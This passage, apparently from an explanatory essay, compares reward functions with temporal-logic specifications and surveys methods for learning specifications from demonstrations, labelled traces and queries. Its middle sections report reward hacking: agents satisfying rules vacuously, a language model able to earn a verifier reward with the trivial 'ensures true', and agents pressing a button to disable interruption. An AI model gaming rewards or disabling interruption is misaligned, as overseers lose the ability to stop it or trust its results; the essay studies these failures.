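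*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which Abel and Dabney later co-wrote, stresses that the proof concerns rewards defined on the original states, and that a richer state can resolve the counterexample. In the direction task, the state would only need to include the agent's first move. Another option is to use several rewards at once, which Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* can characterise any set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. Under Miura's approach, a policy is acceptable if it meets a minimum level on every reward, which is more like joining conditions with "and" than adding rewards together.

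Reward functions can therefore express most of these tasks if someone first works out what the agent has to remember. A learner with only demonstrations doesn't know this, but it can search over formulas or automata to look for the task and the relevant history together.

### Degrees and trade-offs

Reward functions have an advantage over specifications when some acceptable behaviours are better than others. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of policies each can produce. In a deterministic environment, temporal logic cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies, because each policy produces a single trace that scores 0 or 1, so at least two must tie. A Markov reward can rank a robot that recharges in four steps above one that takes forty, and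 both above one that never recharges.

Treating all failures as equal can be worse than treating all successes as equal. Once the robot has touched a lava tile, every continuation violates G ¬lava, so the specification gives the robot no reason to get out. A reward function that penalizes each step in lava gives it a reason to leave.

Subramani and colleagues also found that temporal logic and reward machines can each express rankings of policies that the other cannot. One reason is that a tiny change to a policy can only slightly change its total reward under a reward machine. Suppose a robot on an endless run has a one-in-a-million chance of touching lava at each step. It is virtually certain to touch lava eventually, so it fails G ¬lava, while a robot that has no chance of touching lava passes. A discounted reward with a moderate penalty for touching lava would barely distinguish the two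 robots.

Yes-or-no verdicts can also make a task hard to learn. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) trained agents to visit coloured squares in order on a nine-by-nine grid without hitting walls. When the only reward came at the end, for satisfying the specification, none of 28 training runs produced a successful agent, even with up to two million attempts per run. When agents also received rewards for getting closer to satisfaction, all 28 runs succeeded. Bacchiani proved that these additional rewards don't change which policies are best, so engineers can use them to guide an agent without altering its task.

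*Signal temporal logic* offers a partial remedy when the task itself involves degrees. Its basic statements compare measured quantities with thresholds, and each formula has a numerical score as well as a yes-or-no verdict. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the sign of the score indicates whether the trace satisfies the formula, and the size measures the margin. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) describes the standard scoring, in which "and" takes the lower of the two scores and "or" takes the higher. "Always" is a long series of "ands", so its score is the lowest margin across all moments.

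Suppose the robot must always stay more than one metre from lava. If its distances are 3, 1.5 and 2 metres, the margins are 2, 0.5 and 1, and the score is the smallest margin, 0.5. If the middle distance is 0.8 metres instead, the score is −0.2 and the robot has violated the requirement. Such a score can also partly capture "run as fast as possible", which a yes-or-no specification can express only indirectly. The score for "always run faster than two metres per second" rises with the runner's slowest speed, so an agent that maximises the score has a reason to keep speeding up.

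But graded scores have some of the same problems as rewards. Scores have units, and *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) warns that a formula combining different physical quantities compares, say, metres with degrees Celsius. It suggests rescaling each quantity by its normal operating range, so someone has to choose the ranges. Scores also depend on history, since the score for "always" depends on the worst moment so far. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) and *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) therefore combine graded scores with reward machines.

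The trade-offs return in full when someone adds the scores together. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, distinguish hard requirements, such as staying inside a workspace, from soft ones, such as efficiency. They rate each demonstration by a weighted sum of its scores. With one hard requirement that takes priority over one soft one, their formula gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. A demonstration that misses the hard requirement by 0.2 and meets the soft one with a margin of 1 would then receive

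0.73 × (−0.2) + 0.27 × 1 = 0.12

which is positive, although Puranic and colleagues intend demonstrations that break hard requirements to receive negative rewards. They limit the harm by ending a training attempt as soon as the robot breaks a hard requirement. That safeguard depends on the yes-or-no verdict, which no weighting can override.

### Satisfying a rule by avoiding its condition

An agent can also satisfy a specification without doing what its author intended. Suppose a courier robot has to obey G (pickup → F delivery), which means a delivery follows every pickup. A robot that never picks anything up satisfies the formula because the condition never arises, which is called *vacuous satisfaction*.

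Avoiding a rule's condition is often harmless, as when a robot satisfies the drying rule vacuously by staying out of the water. It becomes a problem when the specification's author assumed the condition would arise. Adding F delivery to the courier's task would force it to make one delivery, but one would be enough however many parcels were waiting. A rule is harder to evade when the robot does not control its condition, as in "a delivery follows every customer's order".

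Bacchiani measured vacuous satisfaction in trained agents. One test used FrozenLake, a standard grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. Bacchiani marked one square "act" and another "reset" and used this specification:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

One eight-move route to the goal visits both marked squares, and another avoids "act". Both satisfy the specification and earn the same ordinary reward. Bacchiani tells such routes apart by checking whether a successful trace would still satisfy the formula if "reset" could never be true. If it would, the reset rule had no effect on that trace.

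Fifty agents trained only on the final yes-or-no verdict satisfied the reset rule vacuously more often than similarly successful agents, by about 24 percentage points on average. Agents that also received rewards for progress did so less often than similarly successful agents, by about 17 points. The result held when Bacchiani varied the reward size and the learning algorithm, but it comes from one small grid. In another test, a simulated taxi had to return to a maintenance point after entering a warning zone. Every trained agent avoided the zone, including those trained on the ordinary taxi reward, so the specification did not cause the avoidance. Because no agent entered the zone, their perfect compliance did not show whether the taxi would return for maintenance when it should.

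Bacchiani proved that weakening a rule, retraining the agent and comparing the two agents can give a misleading answer about whether the rule affected training. An agent that always satisfies the stronger specification also always satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal under both, and any difference between the two trained agents may be due to chance. A syntactic check of 173 published specifications left only 631 of 4,526 formula parts as candidates for this test.

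Models that write specifications can also exploit vacuity. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a language model to write formal specifications for programs and rewards it partly for specifications that a verifier can prove. The model could earn this reward by writing "ensures true", a condition that every program meets, and could score higher than it would with a meaningful specification that fails verification. *SpecRL* therefore gives trivial specifications a reward of zero.

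### Which kinds of reward hacking remain

Vazquez-Chanlatte argues that stating acceptable behaviour explicitly eliminates "entire classes" of reward-hacking bugs. This is right about bugs that come from adding up rewards. Under a specification, an agent cannot make up for touching lava by recharging quickly, and rescaling one task cannot make it override another. The agent also gains nothing from repetition. If every visit to a charger earned a reward of 10, a robot could step on and off one all day, whereas F charger is satisfied after a single visit. The argument assumes that training makes the agent satisfy the specification. A badly trained robot may still walk into the lava, although a monitor would detect the violation.

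Bacchiani trained agents in a DeepMind test environment where an agent heading for a goal may be randomly interrupted, and pressing a button disables the interruption. Of 50 agents trained on the environment's own reward, 47 pressed the button. None of the agents trained on the specification F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed (eventually reach the goal and never press the button) pressed it, with or without additional rewards for progress. These agents satisfied the whole specification only half the time, the highest rate possible given the random interruptions.

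The bugs that remain come from differences between the specification and what its author meant. Besides satisfying a rule vacuously, an agent can exploit a label that is true when the fact it represents is false, as when the empty backup counts as a backup. It can also exploit the omission of a requirement. The agents in DeepMind's environment left the button alone because Bacchiani had mentioned it in the specification. If the specification had been only F goal, they would have had a reason to press the button, since an interruption could stop them from reaching the goal.

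## Learning a specification from demonstrations

Premise 3 of the argument is that a learner can recover a specification from evidence people can supply. Demonstrations are often the easiest evidence to supply, because someone only has to do the task while a computer records the trace. But each trace satisfies an enormous number of specifications. When an operator drives the grid robot around the lava to a charger, the run satisfies "recharge", "never touch lava", "begin by going north" and "do anything at all". The learner has to choose among these without seeing any run the operator would call wrong.

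### Comparing demonstrators with chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues look for candidate specifications that the demonstrators satisfy much more often than they would by chance. For each candidate φ, their method compares p, the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ, with q, the probability that an agent choosing every action at random would satisfy it. For example, if half the tiles on a grid are chargers, a robot that ends up on one gives little evidence that it was trying to reach a charger.

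The learner also needs a model of how someone pursuing φ behaves. Many models would give the right success rate p. The *principle of maximum entropy* selects the one that adds no other assumptions, so the learner does not credit the operator with a fondness for left turns. In this model, the probability of a trace is

- its probability under random actions × p/q, if it satisfies φ
- its probability under random actions × (1 − p)/(1 − q), if it does not.

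The model demonstrator is thus a random agent whose acceptable traces have all become more likely by the same factor.

With n independent demonstrations, the learner multiplies their probabilities together. The random-action terms are the same for every candidate, so they cancel in any comparison. Since pn demonstrations satisfy φ and (1 − p)n do not, what remains is

(p/q)^(pn) × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^((1 − p)n)

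This can also be written with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If B(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p, then

D_KL(B(p) ‖ B(q)) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the probability of a candidate given the demonstrations, called its *posterior* probability, is

Pr(φ | demonstrations) ∝ exp(n · D_KL(B(p) ‖ B(q))) if p ≥ q, and 0 otherwise.

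This assumes all candidates were equally likely beforehand. The condition p ≥ q is necessary because the divergence is the same for a specification and its complement. Without it, five runs that recharge and avoid lava would support "touch lava or fail to recharge" as strongly as the real task.

Suppose that a robot wandering at random reaches a charger in half its runs, but reaches one without touching lava in only a tenth. An operator gives five demonstrations, all of which recharge and avoid lava. Both candidate specifications therefore have p = 1, and the weight simplifies to (1/q)^5. "Recharge" gets 2^5 = 32 and "recharge and never touch lava" gets 10^5 = 100,000, which is 3,125 times as much. If the robot had touched lava in one demonstration, the stricter candidate would have p = 0.8 and a weight of 8^4 × (0.2/0.9), or about 910, which is still more than 32.

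### Why the choice of candidates matters

The same preference for strict candidates can lead to a useless specification, such as the set containing only the five demonstrations. If each run has ten moves and every move succeeds, there are 4^10 possible runs, so q for this set is 5/4^10, or about 1 in 210,000, and its weight is about 4 × 10^26. No other set scores higher, but a robot using this specification would treat any other route to the charger as a failure.

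Either the *hypothesis class* or a *prior* can prevent this. The hypothesis class is the set of candidates that the learner can consider, and it may leave out such sets. A prior gives each candidate a weight before the learner sees any demonstrations, commonly by halving the weight for every bit needed to write the candidate down. Listing five runs of ten moves takes 100 bits, so the list's prior is 2^−100, and multiplying this by 4 × 10^26 gives a final weight of 0.0003. The formula F charger ∧ G ¬lava has six symbols. At four bits per symbol, its prior is 2^−24 and its final weight is 0.006, higher than the list's.

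F charger alone has a higher final weight than both, at 32 × 2^−8, or 0.125, because it has only two symbols. With this prior, the learner would leave out the lava rule after five perfect demonstrations, though two more would be enough for it to include the rule. The demonstrations are the same as before, so the different answer comes only from the prior. A prior that favors simplicity lowers the weight of any safety rule that makes the task longer to state.

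Any method that sees only acceptable behaviour has to balance keeping the specification concise against accepting as few traces as possible. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione et al., 2022) makes both goals explicit in its algorithms for learning formulas and automata.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues relied on the hypothesis class, the set of candidate specifications. In their experiment, the robot already had the rules about lava and recharging, and an operator gave five demonstrations to convey the rest of the task. Each of the 930 candidates combined the known rules with one more formula from a small grammar over the four colours. Some of these formulas were strange, such as one requiring the robot to be wet before entering lava.

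Computing p for a candidate is quick, but computing q can require counting a vast number of traces, so the search algorithm avoids computing q where it can. If every trace that satisfies one candidate also satisfies another, the second candidate's q must be at least as high. When the same demonstrations satisfy both, the second therefore cannot be the better choice, and the algorithm can skip it. The algorithm starts from the specification that no trace satisfies and works upwards to less strict ones. It computes q only for candidates that more demonstrations satisfy than any candidate directly below them.

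The search computed q 172 times, covering about 18% of the candidates, and took roughly 95 seconds. It selected exactly the intended rule, "do not recharge while wet". That is a good result for five demonstrations, but the researchers' choice of grammar made the problem easier. The grammar could express the intended rule but not "one of these five runs", and it happened to contain no stricter rule that fitted the demonstrations equally well. A larger grammar might have contained one. The experiment also covered only one task on one grid.

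### Building a task from templates

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) narrow the hypothesis class differently in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. Their method, *Bayesian specification inference*, represents every task as a combination of three kinds of clause, which require that conditions hold throughout, that subtasks eventually get done, or that some subtasks come before others. The learner only has to work out which conditions, subtasks and orderings belong in the formula.

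Their method doesn't compute q, because it assumes no knowledge of how the world works. It treats each clause as if random behaviour would satisfy it half the time, so every additional clause doubles the weight a formula gets from each demonstration that satisfies the formula. When Shah and colleagues tried a score that ignored the number of clauses, the learner favoured simple formulas that every demonstration satisfied but conveyed little about the task.

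In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) tested their method on setting a dinner table. Six people gave 71 demonstrations, placing up to eight pieces without touching a centrepiece. The true task required the large plate to go down before the small one, and the small plate before the bowl. They report over 90% similarity between the learned and true specifications, measured by shared clauses.

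The result depended on the prior over orderings. With a prior that arranged the subtasks in separate chains, the true specification was always among the five most probable. With a prior that allowed branching and favoured longer sequences, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to be set down before the spoon. This rule was not in the true specification, but only four of the demonstrations broke it.

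The maximum-entropy score would not reliably prevent such mistakes. Suppose 67 of 71 people put the fork down first, when chance would produce that order half the time. The weight of "fork before spoon" would be about 5 × 10^14. It would be this high because people put the fork down first far more often than chance, but the recordings don't show whether the order is a requirement or a habit. An unnecessary ordering does little harm when people set a table, but in other tasks it could make a robot reject the only safe way to finish.

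The 2019 version can also learn from unacceptable runs. Shah and colleagues applied it to 24 simulated air-combat exercises, in which an expert judged whether each of three objectives had been met. On exercises held back from training, its best F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88. Neural networks trained on the same data scored between 0.48 and 0.53. However, the formula learned from all 24 exercises for "lose no more than a quarter of friendly aircraft" also required the attacking aircraft to release their weapons, which had often coincided with meeting that objective.

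### Searching among automata

Templates and small grammars require someone to guess in advance what form the task will take. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, drop that requirement and search among automata in general. There are infinitely many of these, so the method, known as DISS, cannot test them one by one. Instead, it guesses which undemonstrated runs would have been acceptable and uses the guesses to decide which automaton to try next:

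1. It proposes a small automaton that agrees with all the guesses so far.
2. It works out how a fairly competent agent with that task would behave, and finds a point where the demonstrator did something surprising.
3. It picks a run that departs from the demonstration at that point, reverses the automaton's verdict on that run, and adds the new verdict to its guesses.

The search then starts again. A bad guess can lead it in the wrong direction, so it regularly returns to one of the better sets of guesses it has already found.

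Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues illustrate this on a windy version of the grid. The robot slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a charger. The detour would be surprising if the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, because a more direct route was available. DISS therefore tentatively labels the direct route as unacceptable. One of the simplest automata that reject that route and accept the demonstrated one contains the drying rule.

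DISS scores each automaton by adding its size to the total surprise of the demonstrations, with lower scores being better. An automaton that accepted only the demonstrated runs would make them unsurprising but would need many states and transitions. The size term penalizes this complexity in the same way as the prior that halves with every bit.

In one test, DISS was given a single unfinished demonstration and considered only automata that required recharging and avoiding lava. It found a highly probable automaton in fewer than six proposals. In a harder test, it was given two complete demonstrations and could consider any automaton over the four colours. In both tests, the most probable automaton included the drying rule, and DISS found better-scoring automata than a search that tried them in order of size.

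Neither automaton matched the true one exactly. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the map and the 15-step planning limit, which made some of the alternatives impossible to distinguish. They had also helped the learner by deleting blank tiles from the guessed examples and merging repeated colours. These edits steer the search away from automata that count, so a rule such as "spend no more than three steps in water" would be hard to learn.

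### Looking for a cheaper route

In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) start from the observation that people don't usually take more trouble than a task requires. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the specification while keeping some quantity, such as the length of the path, within a known factor of the lowest possible value.

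Their algorithm begins with the smallest formulas and tries larger ones only when the smaller ones fail. For each formula that fits the demonstrations, a planner looks for a trajectory that satisfies the formula at a much lower cost than the demonstrator's. If it finds one, the formula can't be the whole task, because a demonstrator with that task would have chosen a lower-cost trajectory. The planner's trajectory must break some rule that the formula lacks, so the algorithm records it as unacceptable and looks for another formula. Without the assumption that demonstrators keep cost low, the algorithm couldn't reject a formula that every trajectory satisfies.

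Chou and colleagues prove that this procedure returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations. The proof requires that the true formula is in the hypothesis class and that the planner finds a trajectory with a lower objective value whenever one exists. The faster planner they propose for complicated robots has no such guarantee.

The shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations may still be wrong. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, a robot has to fetch a mug, visit a coffee machine and then go to a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. The algorithm learned from one demonstration that the mug comes before the coffee, but not that the coffee comes before the goal. The best route on that floor plan passed the coffee machine before the goal, so a demonstrator would have taken it whether or not the task required that order. The true formula and the incomplete one were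 the same size, and the algorithm could have returned either.

A second demonstration, on another floor plan, showed that the order mattered. There the robot had to double back to reach the coffee machine before the goal, which would have wasted effort if either order were allowed. Repeating the first demonstration a hundred times on the first floor plan would not have revealed this, because the extra information came from the change of surroundings. A robot left with several candidate specifications could try to satisfy all of them at once, but here that would just mean following the stricter one.

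The method also worked on more realistic machines. A robot arm with seven joints learned from two human demonstrations in virtual reality to fill a cup, pick it up and deliver it, while holding it in a suitable position. The algorithm rejected two incomplete formulas before finding the right one, and each attempt took about 30 minutes. Both demonstrations passed through an irrelevant region, but the learned formula did not include it because passing through took no extra effort. In another task, a quadrotor had to inspect three places around a building without hitting it. After one demonstration, the algorithm misclassified the building as a place to visit and one of the places as an obstacle. With two or more demonstrations, it recovered the true formula.

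### What the methods take for granted

All four methods need a competent demonstrator, but the level of competence required varies. The maximum-entropy method requires only that demonstrators do at least as well as chance. Chou and colleagues' method requires an upper limit on how inefficient the demonstrator is. If that limit is too low, the algorithm will infer rules that don't exist to account for ordinary clumsiness.

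The demonstrators also have to be doing the same task. If one driver is trying to save fuel and another to save time, a learner that assumes a shared aim may mistake their personal preferences for rules. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by inferring the demonstrators' shared constraints separately from their individual preferences.

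Three of the methods also require a model of the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the world. The maximum-entropy method uses it to compute q, DISS uses it to predict how a competent agent would behave, and Chou and colleagues use it to plan lower-cost trajectories. An error in this model can change the learned task. If the model omits the floor's slope towards the charger, the learner will underestimate how often a robot acting at random would arrive there, and will treat each arrival as stronger evidence of intent than it is. Bayesian specification inference avoids this requirement by counting clauses, but it therefore gives the same credit for satisfying an easy clause as a hard one.

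The learner must also have the right propositions. The robot on the grid could learn the drying rule because someone had given it the propositions *water* and *dryer*. Chou and colleagues' algorithm can learn where in space a proposition holds, but it must be given the number of propositions. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) recovers reward machines from incomplete observations of an optimal policy, without seeing the rewards or the machine's states. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) extends this to cases where the labelling function is also unknown. Its method still needs a model of the environment and an upper limit on the number of states in the machine. The learned machine is only meant to lead to the same behaviour as the true one, so somebody would still have to work out what the learned labels mean.

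*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) needs even less information supplied in advance because it learns an automaton from raw observations such as images. However, it learns from an agent's reinforcement learning experience rather than from demonstrations, so it is better suited to tasks that already have a reward than to tasks that someone has in mind but has not specified.

Even when the propositions are well chosen, sensors can record their values wrongly. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for up to k wrong true-or-false values in each trace. Its learner groups each recorded trace with every trace that differs from it by at most k values, and looks for a short formula that correctly classifies at least one trace in each group. Unlike the methods above, it needs examples of bad behaviour as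 well as good.

The results show how much damage a few wrong values can do. In one test the true rule was that the air conditioning must come on one step after a room is both hot and occupied. In three of four cases the new method learned

G (air_conditioning → occupied)

which reverses the implication and leaves out the heat. A controller that never switched the air conditioning on would satisfy it vacuously. In a second set of tests, Fahim and colleagues report recovering parts of the true formula in five of six cases, but none of the six learned formulas was exactly right. The most worrying case for safety is G ¬x, "x never happens", because the learner returned ¬x, which prohibits x only at the first step. An existing tool did worse on the same data and learned G x, "x always happens". For the grid robot, these mistakes would turn "never touch lava" into "don't start on lava" and "always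 stay on lava".

### Why demonstrations rarely reveal prohibitions

Prohibitions are difficult to learn even from perfect demonstrations. A demonstrator who does the task properly never touches lava, so the learner has to infer the rule from something that didn't happen. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a robot acting at random would touch lava. If it would do so in half its runs, five demonstrations without lava contact give G ¬lava ("never touch lava") a weight of 32, compared with 1 for a specification that permits everything. If it would do so in only one run in a hundred, the same five demonstrations give a weight of 1.05, and reaching a weight of 100 would take about 460 demonstrations.

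This is a serious limitation for premise 3, because many of the actions that people most want to prohibit are disastrous and unlikely to occur at random. Suppose the company with the untidy servers wants its agent to learn never to erase the backups. An agent typing random commands would almost never erase them, and the administrators never do either, so their logs give a maximum-entropy learner almost no evidence for the prohibition.

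Chou and colleagues' approach can do better when the prohibited action would have been useful. If the shortest path crosses the lava and the demonstrator goes around it, a single detour is good evidence of a rule against crossing it. Demonstrations provide this evidence only when the lava is in the way. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues point out that if there is no lava where the demonstrations take place, no learner can discover from them that the robot should avoid it.

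Asking the demonstrator to show what not to do may mean spilling a drink or crashing into an obstacle, as Chou and colleagues note. A safer option is to choose more informative situations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) has the learner pick start and goal positions for which a demonstration would most reduce its uncertainty about where the robot may go. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) also relies on demonstrators acting optimally, and learns collision-avoidance constraints for a quadcopter and a swimming robot without unsafe examples. Both approaches still need a situation in which obeying the rule affects what the demonstrator does.

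Even then, different sets of constraints can account for the same demonstrations, as *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) explains. According to the paper, the usual response is to look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations likely. This is another preference for simplicity, and it can miss a real constraint that the demonstrations didn't test.

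The learned rule may also describe the wrong thing. Suppose an expert flying a drone never hits a tree, and never flies towards one too fast to turn away in time. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that standard methods for learning constraints rule out every state from which failure is inevitable given the expert's dynamics, not just the states where the drone has already crashed. This is useful for the same drone, because it can then avoid states from which it could not recover. But a heavier drone that turns more slowly needs more room, so a constraint learned from the lighter one could let it get too close, whereas the rule "don't hit a tree" would apply to both.

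When engineers already know a prohibition, they can write it down and let the learner find only the rest of the specification, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did with the prohibition on lava. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) also combines specification learning with safety constraints. To learn a prohibition that nobody has thought to write down, the learner needs evidence that careful demonstrators seldom provide, such as examples of behaviour labelled unacceptable.

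## Learning a specification from labelled behaviour and questions

One trace labelled unacceptable can be as informative as hundreds of careful demonstrations. If the company with the untidy servers shows a learner one run in which the agent erases the backups, and labels it unacceptable, the learner can rule out every specification that permits that run.

But the label doesn't tell the learner what was wrong with the run. Suppose someone labels two runs of the grid robot:

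- acceptable: ∅, {water}, ∅, {dryer}, {charger}
- unacceptable: ∅, {water}, ∅, ∅, {charger}

The smallest formula that fits both labels is F dryer, "eventually visit a drying tile". It accepts a robot that recharges wet and dries off afterwards, and rejects one that never gets wet. A third label, on a run that goes straight to a charger, would refute the formula. A *passive* learner gets that label only if it happens to be in the data, while an *active* learner can ask for it.

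### Fitting a fixed set of labels

In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) define passive learning as finding the smallest formula that accepts every acceptable trace in a data set and rejects every unacceptable one. Without the size requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a learner could list the steps at which the two kinds of trace differ. For the two runs above, it could return X X X dryer ("be on a drying tile at the fourth step"), which fits the labels but doesn't capture the intended task.

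Several methods use a *SAT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once, to search for a formula. The conditions describe an unknown formula with n parts and whether each trace satisfies it. The learner starts with n = 1 and increases n whenever the solver finds that no formula of that size fits, so the first formula it finds is as small as possible. Other methods enumerate formulas directly or use neural networks to find promising ones. The two neural methods that Neider and Roy compare tolerate wrong labels but offer no guarantees.

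Exact search becomes slow as formulas grow. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) proves that finding a smallest formula is NP-complete for most combinations of operators, even if the traces use an alphabet of only two or three letters. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. The problem is already hard with just "eventually" and "and", which are both needed even for a task as simple as "visit a dryer, then a charger", or F (dryer ∧ F charger). *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves hardness for LTL as a whole. Longer formulas slow the search much more than extra traces do. In the simple search that Mascle and colleagues analyse, doubling the number of traces doubles the maximum running time, whereas with a three-letter alphabet each additional symbol in the formula multiplies it by 32.

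People also mislabel traces, and an exact learner has to find a formula that fits the mistakes too. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on 148 data sets based on common types of specification. When 5% of the labels were wrong, the number of data sets on which an exact learner ran out of time rose from 36 to 124, and the average size of its formulas rose from 3.76 to 5.96. The paper's method returns the smallest formula that disagrees with at most a chosen share of the labels. With that share set at 5%, it ran out of time on 87 of the noisy data sets, and its formulas had an average size of 2.95.

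This tolerance is risky when unacceptable traces are rare. If the company labels 100 runs, and the agent erases the backups in two of them, a specification that permits everything gets only 2% of the labels wrong. A learner with a 5% tolerance could therefore ignore the two runs that matter most. Gaglione and colleagues describe the same problem in a data set with one acceptable trace and 99 unacceptable ones. One of their algorithms deals with it by giving each kind of trace half of the total weight. In the backup example, permitting everything would then count as 50% wrong, but each "unacceptable" label would count as much as 49 "acceptable" ones, so a mistake in one of them would badly distort the learned specification.

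### L* and its two kinds of question

Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of labelled traces is also NP-hard, as Gold proved in 1978. The problem becomes much easier if the learner can choose its questions and the teacher can answer them. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, uses two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a trace is acceptable. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it accepts exactly the right traces. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a trace that the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects.

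L* treats two beginnings of a run as the same state until it finds a continuation that makes one acceptable and the other unacceptable. For example, to learn the drying rule with only water, drying and charging tiles, L* first queries the empty run and the three runs of one step. All four are acceptable, so its first automaton has one state and accepts every run. The teacher rejects this automaton with the counterexample "water, charger".

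L* can now tell the empty run and "water" apart. Both are acceptable if the robot stops there, but going on to a charger is acceptable only after the empty run. L* therefore adds "then a charger" as a test and applies it to every beginning it has recorded:

| Beginning of the run | If the run stops here | If a charger comes next | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | acceptable | acceptable | Dry |
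| water | acceptable | unacceptable | Wet |
| water, charger | unacceptable | unacceptable | Failed |

These are the three states of the automaton for the drying rule. To find the transitions, L* adds one tile to each beginning and looks for the row with the same labels. For example, "water, dryer" has the same labels as "nothing", so a drying tile leads from Wet back to Dry. A new pattern of labels would have added a fourth state. The teacher then confirms the automaton. The process takes two equivalence queries and labels for 17 runs, including the empty run and the counterexample.

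According to *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025), Angluin proved that L* finds the smallest correct automaton in time polynomial in the automaton's size and the length of the longest counterexample. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, have since written a version of L* with a computer-checked proof of correctness. Their proof shows that L* will finish if the membership answers describe a set that some finite automaton can recognise and every counterexample is genuine. The result is certain to be correct only if the teacher never approves a wrong automaton.

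Ordinary users can't be relied on to meet the second demand. To approve an automaton, they would have to compare its verdicts on infinitely many traces with an intention they have never written down. A user who approved the first automaton in the example would have accepted a specification that permits everything. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, accepted that it may be unreasonable to expect even an expert to answer equivalence queries correctly. Her example is the concept of which poker hands beat which. Any poker player can say which of two hands wins, but checking a proposed definition of "beats" is harder.

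Individual cases can also be difficult to present. Angluin points out that a program learning to recognise tumours might have difficulty generating a realistic X-ray with the features its query requires. *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) notes that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every automaton from membership queries alone, so L* cannot drop the equivalence queries.

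### Asking where two formulas disagree

Roy and Huang avoid equivalence queries by limiting the hypothesis class to LTLf formulas up to a certain size and comparing these candidates with one another. The teacher only has to judge single traces. The algorithm has six steps:

1. The teacher labels a few initial traces.
2. The learner enumerates formulas, smallest first, and keeps every formula that agrees with all the labels. These formulas make up the *version space*. The smallest one becomes the current hypothesis.
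3. The learner takes another formula from the version space, called a rival, and looks for a *distinguishing trace*, which is a trace that one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the learner discards the rival without asking anything.
4. If there is a distinguishing trace, the teacher labels it. Either answer refutes one of the two formulas. If it refutes the hypothesis, the rival becomes the new hypothesis. The learner then discards every formula in the version space that disagrees with the label.
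5. The learner repeats steps 3 and 4 until it can't distinguish any remaining formula from the hypothesis. It then adds the formulas of the next size and continues up to the size limit.
6. If the teacher is willing, the learner tests the final hypothesis on fresh traces.

To find a distinguishing trace, the learner first tries a pool of short traces. If the two formulas agree on all of them, it searches systematically, tracking what each formula still requires. For example, suppose the formulas are ¬charger U dryer ("stay off chargers until reaching a drying tile") and F dryer ("eventually reach a drying tile"). If the robot steps on a charger before reaching a drying tile, it can no longer satisfy the first formula, but it can still satisfy the second by reaching a drying tile later. So {charger}, {dryer} is a distinguishing trace, and a user can judge it without seeing either formula.

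Roy and Huang illustrate the algorithm with a robot that picks up and delivers objects. The user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between, which in LTLf is

G (pickup → X (¬pickup U deliver))

The user first labels two traces, accepting a pickup followed by a delivery and rejecting a pickup and delivery at the same moment. The learner then asks whether something required is missing, and the user replies that the object should be delivered after a pickup. This hint becomes the formula G (pickup → F deliver), and the learner begins with candidates that are consistent with it. The formula captures only part of the task, since it still allows the simultaneous pickup and delivery that the user rejected.

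At one point the hypothesis is G (pickup → F X deliver), which requires a delivery at some later step but allows any number of pickups before it. The rival is the formula the user has in mind. The learner finds a trace that the two formulas classify differently, {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, and queries the user about it. The user rejects the trace, so the rival becomes the hypothesis. The learner stops when it can't distinguish any remaining formula from the new hypothesis. The run takes 16 membership queries, including the first two, or 20 without the hint.

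### How many questions it took

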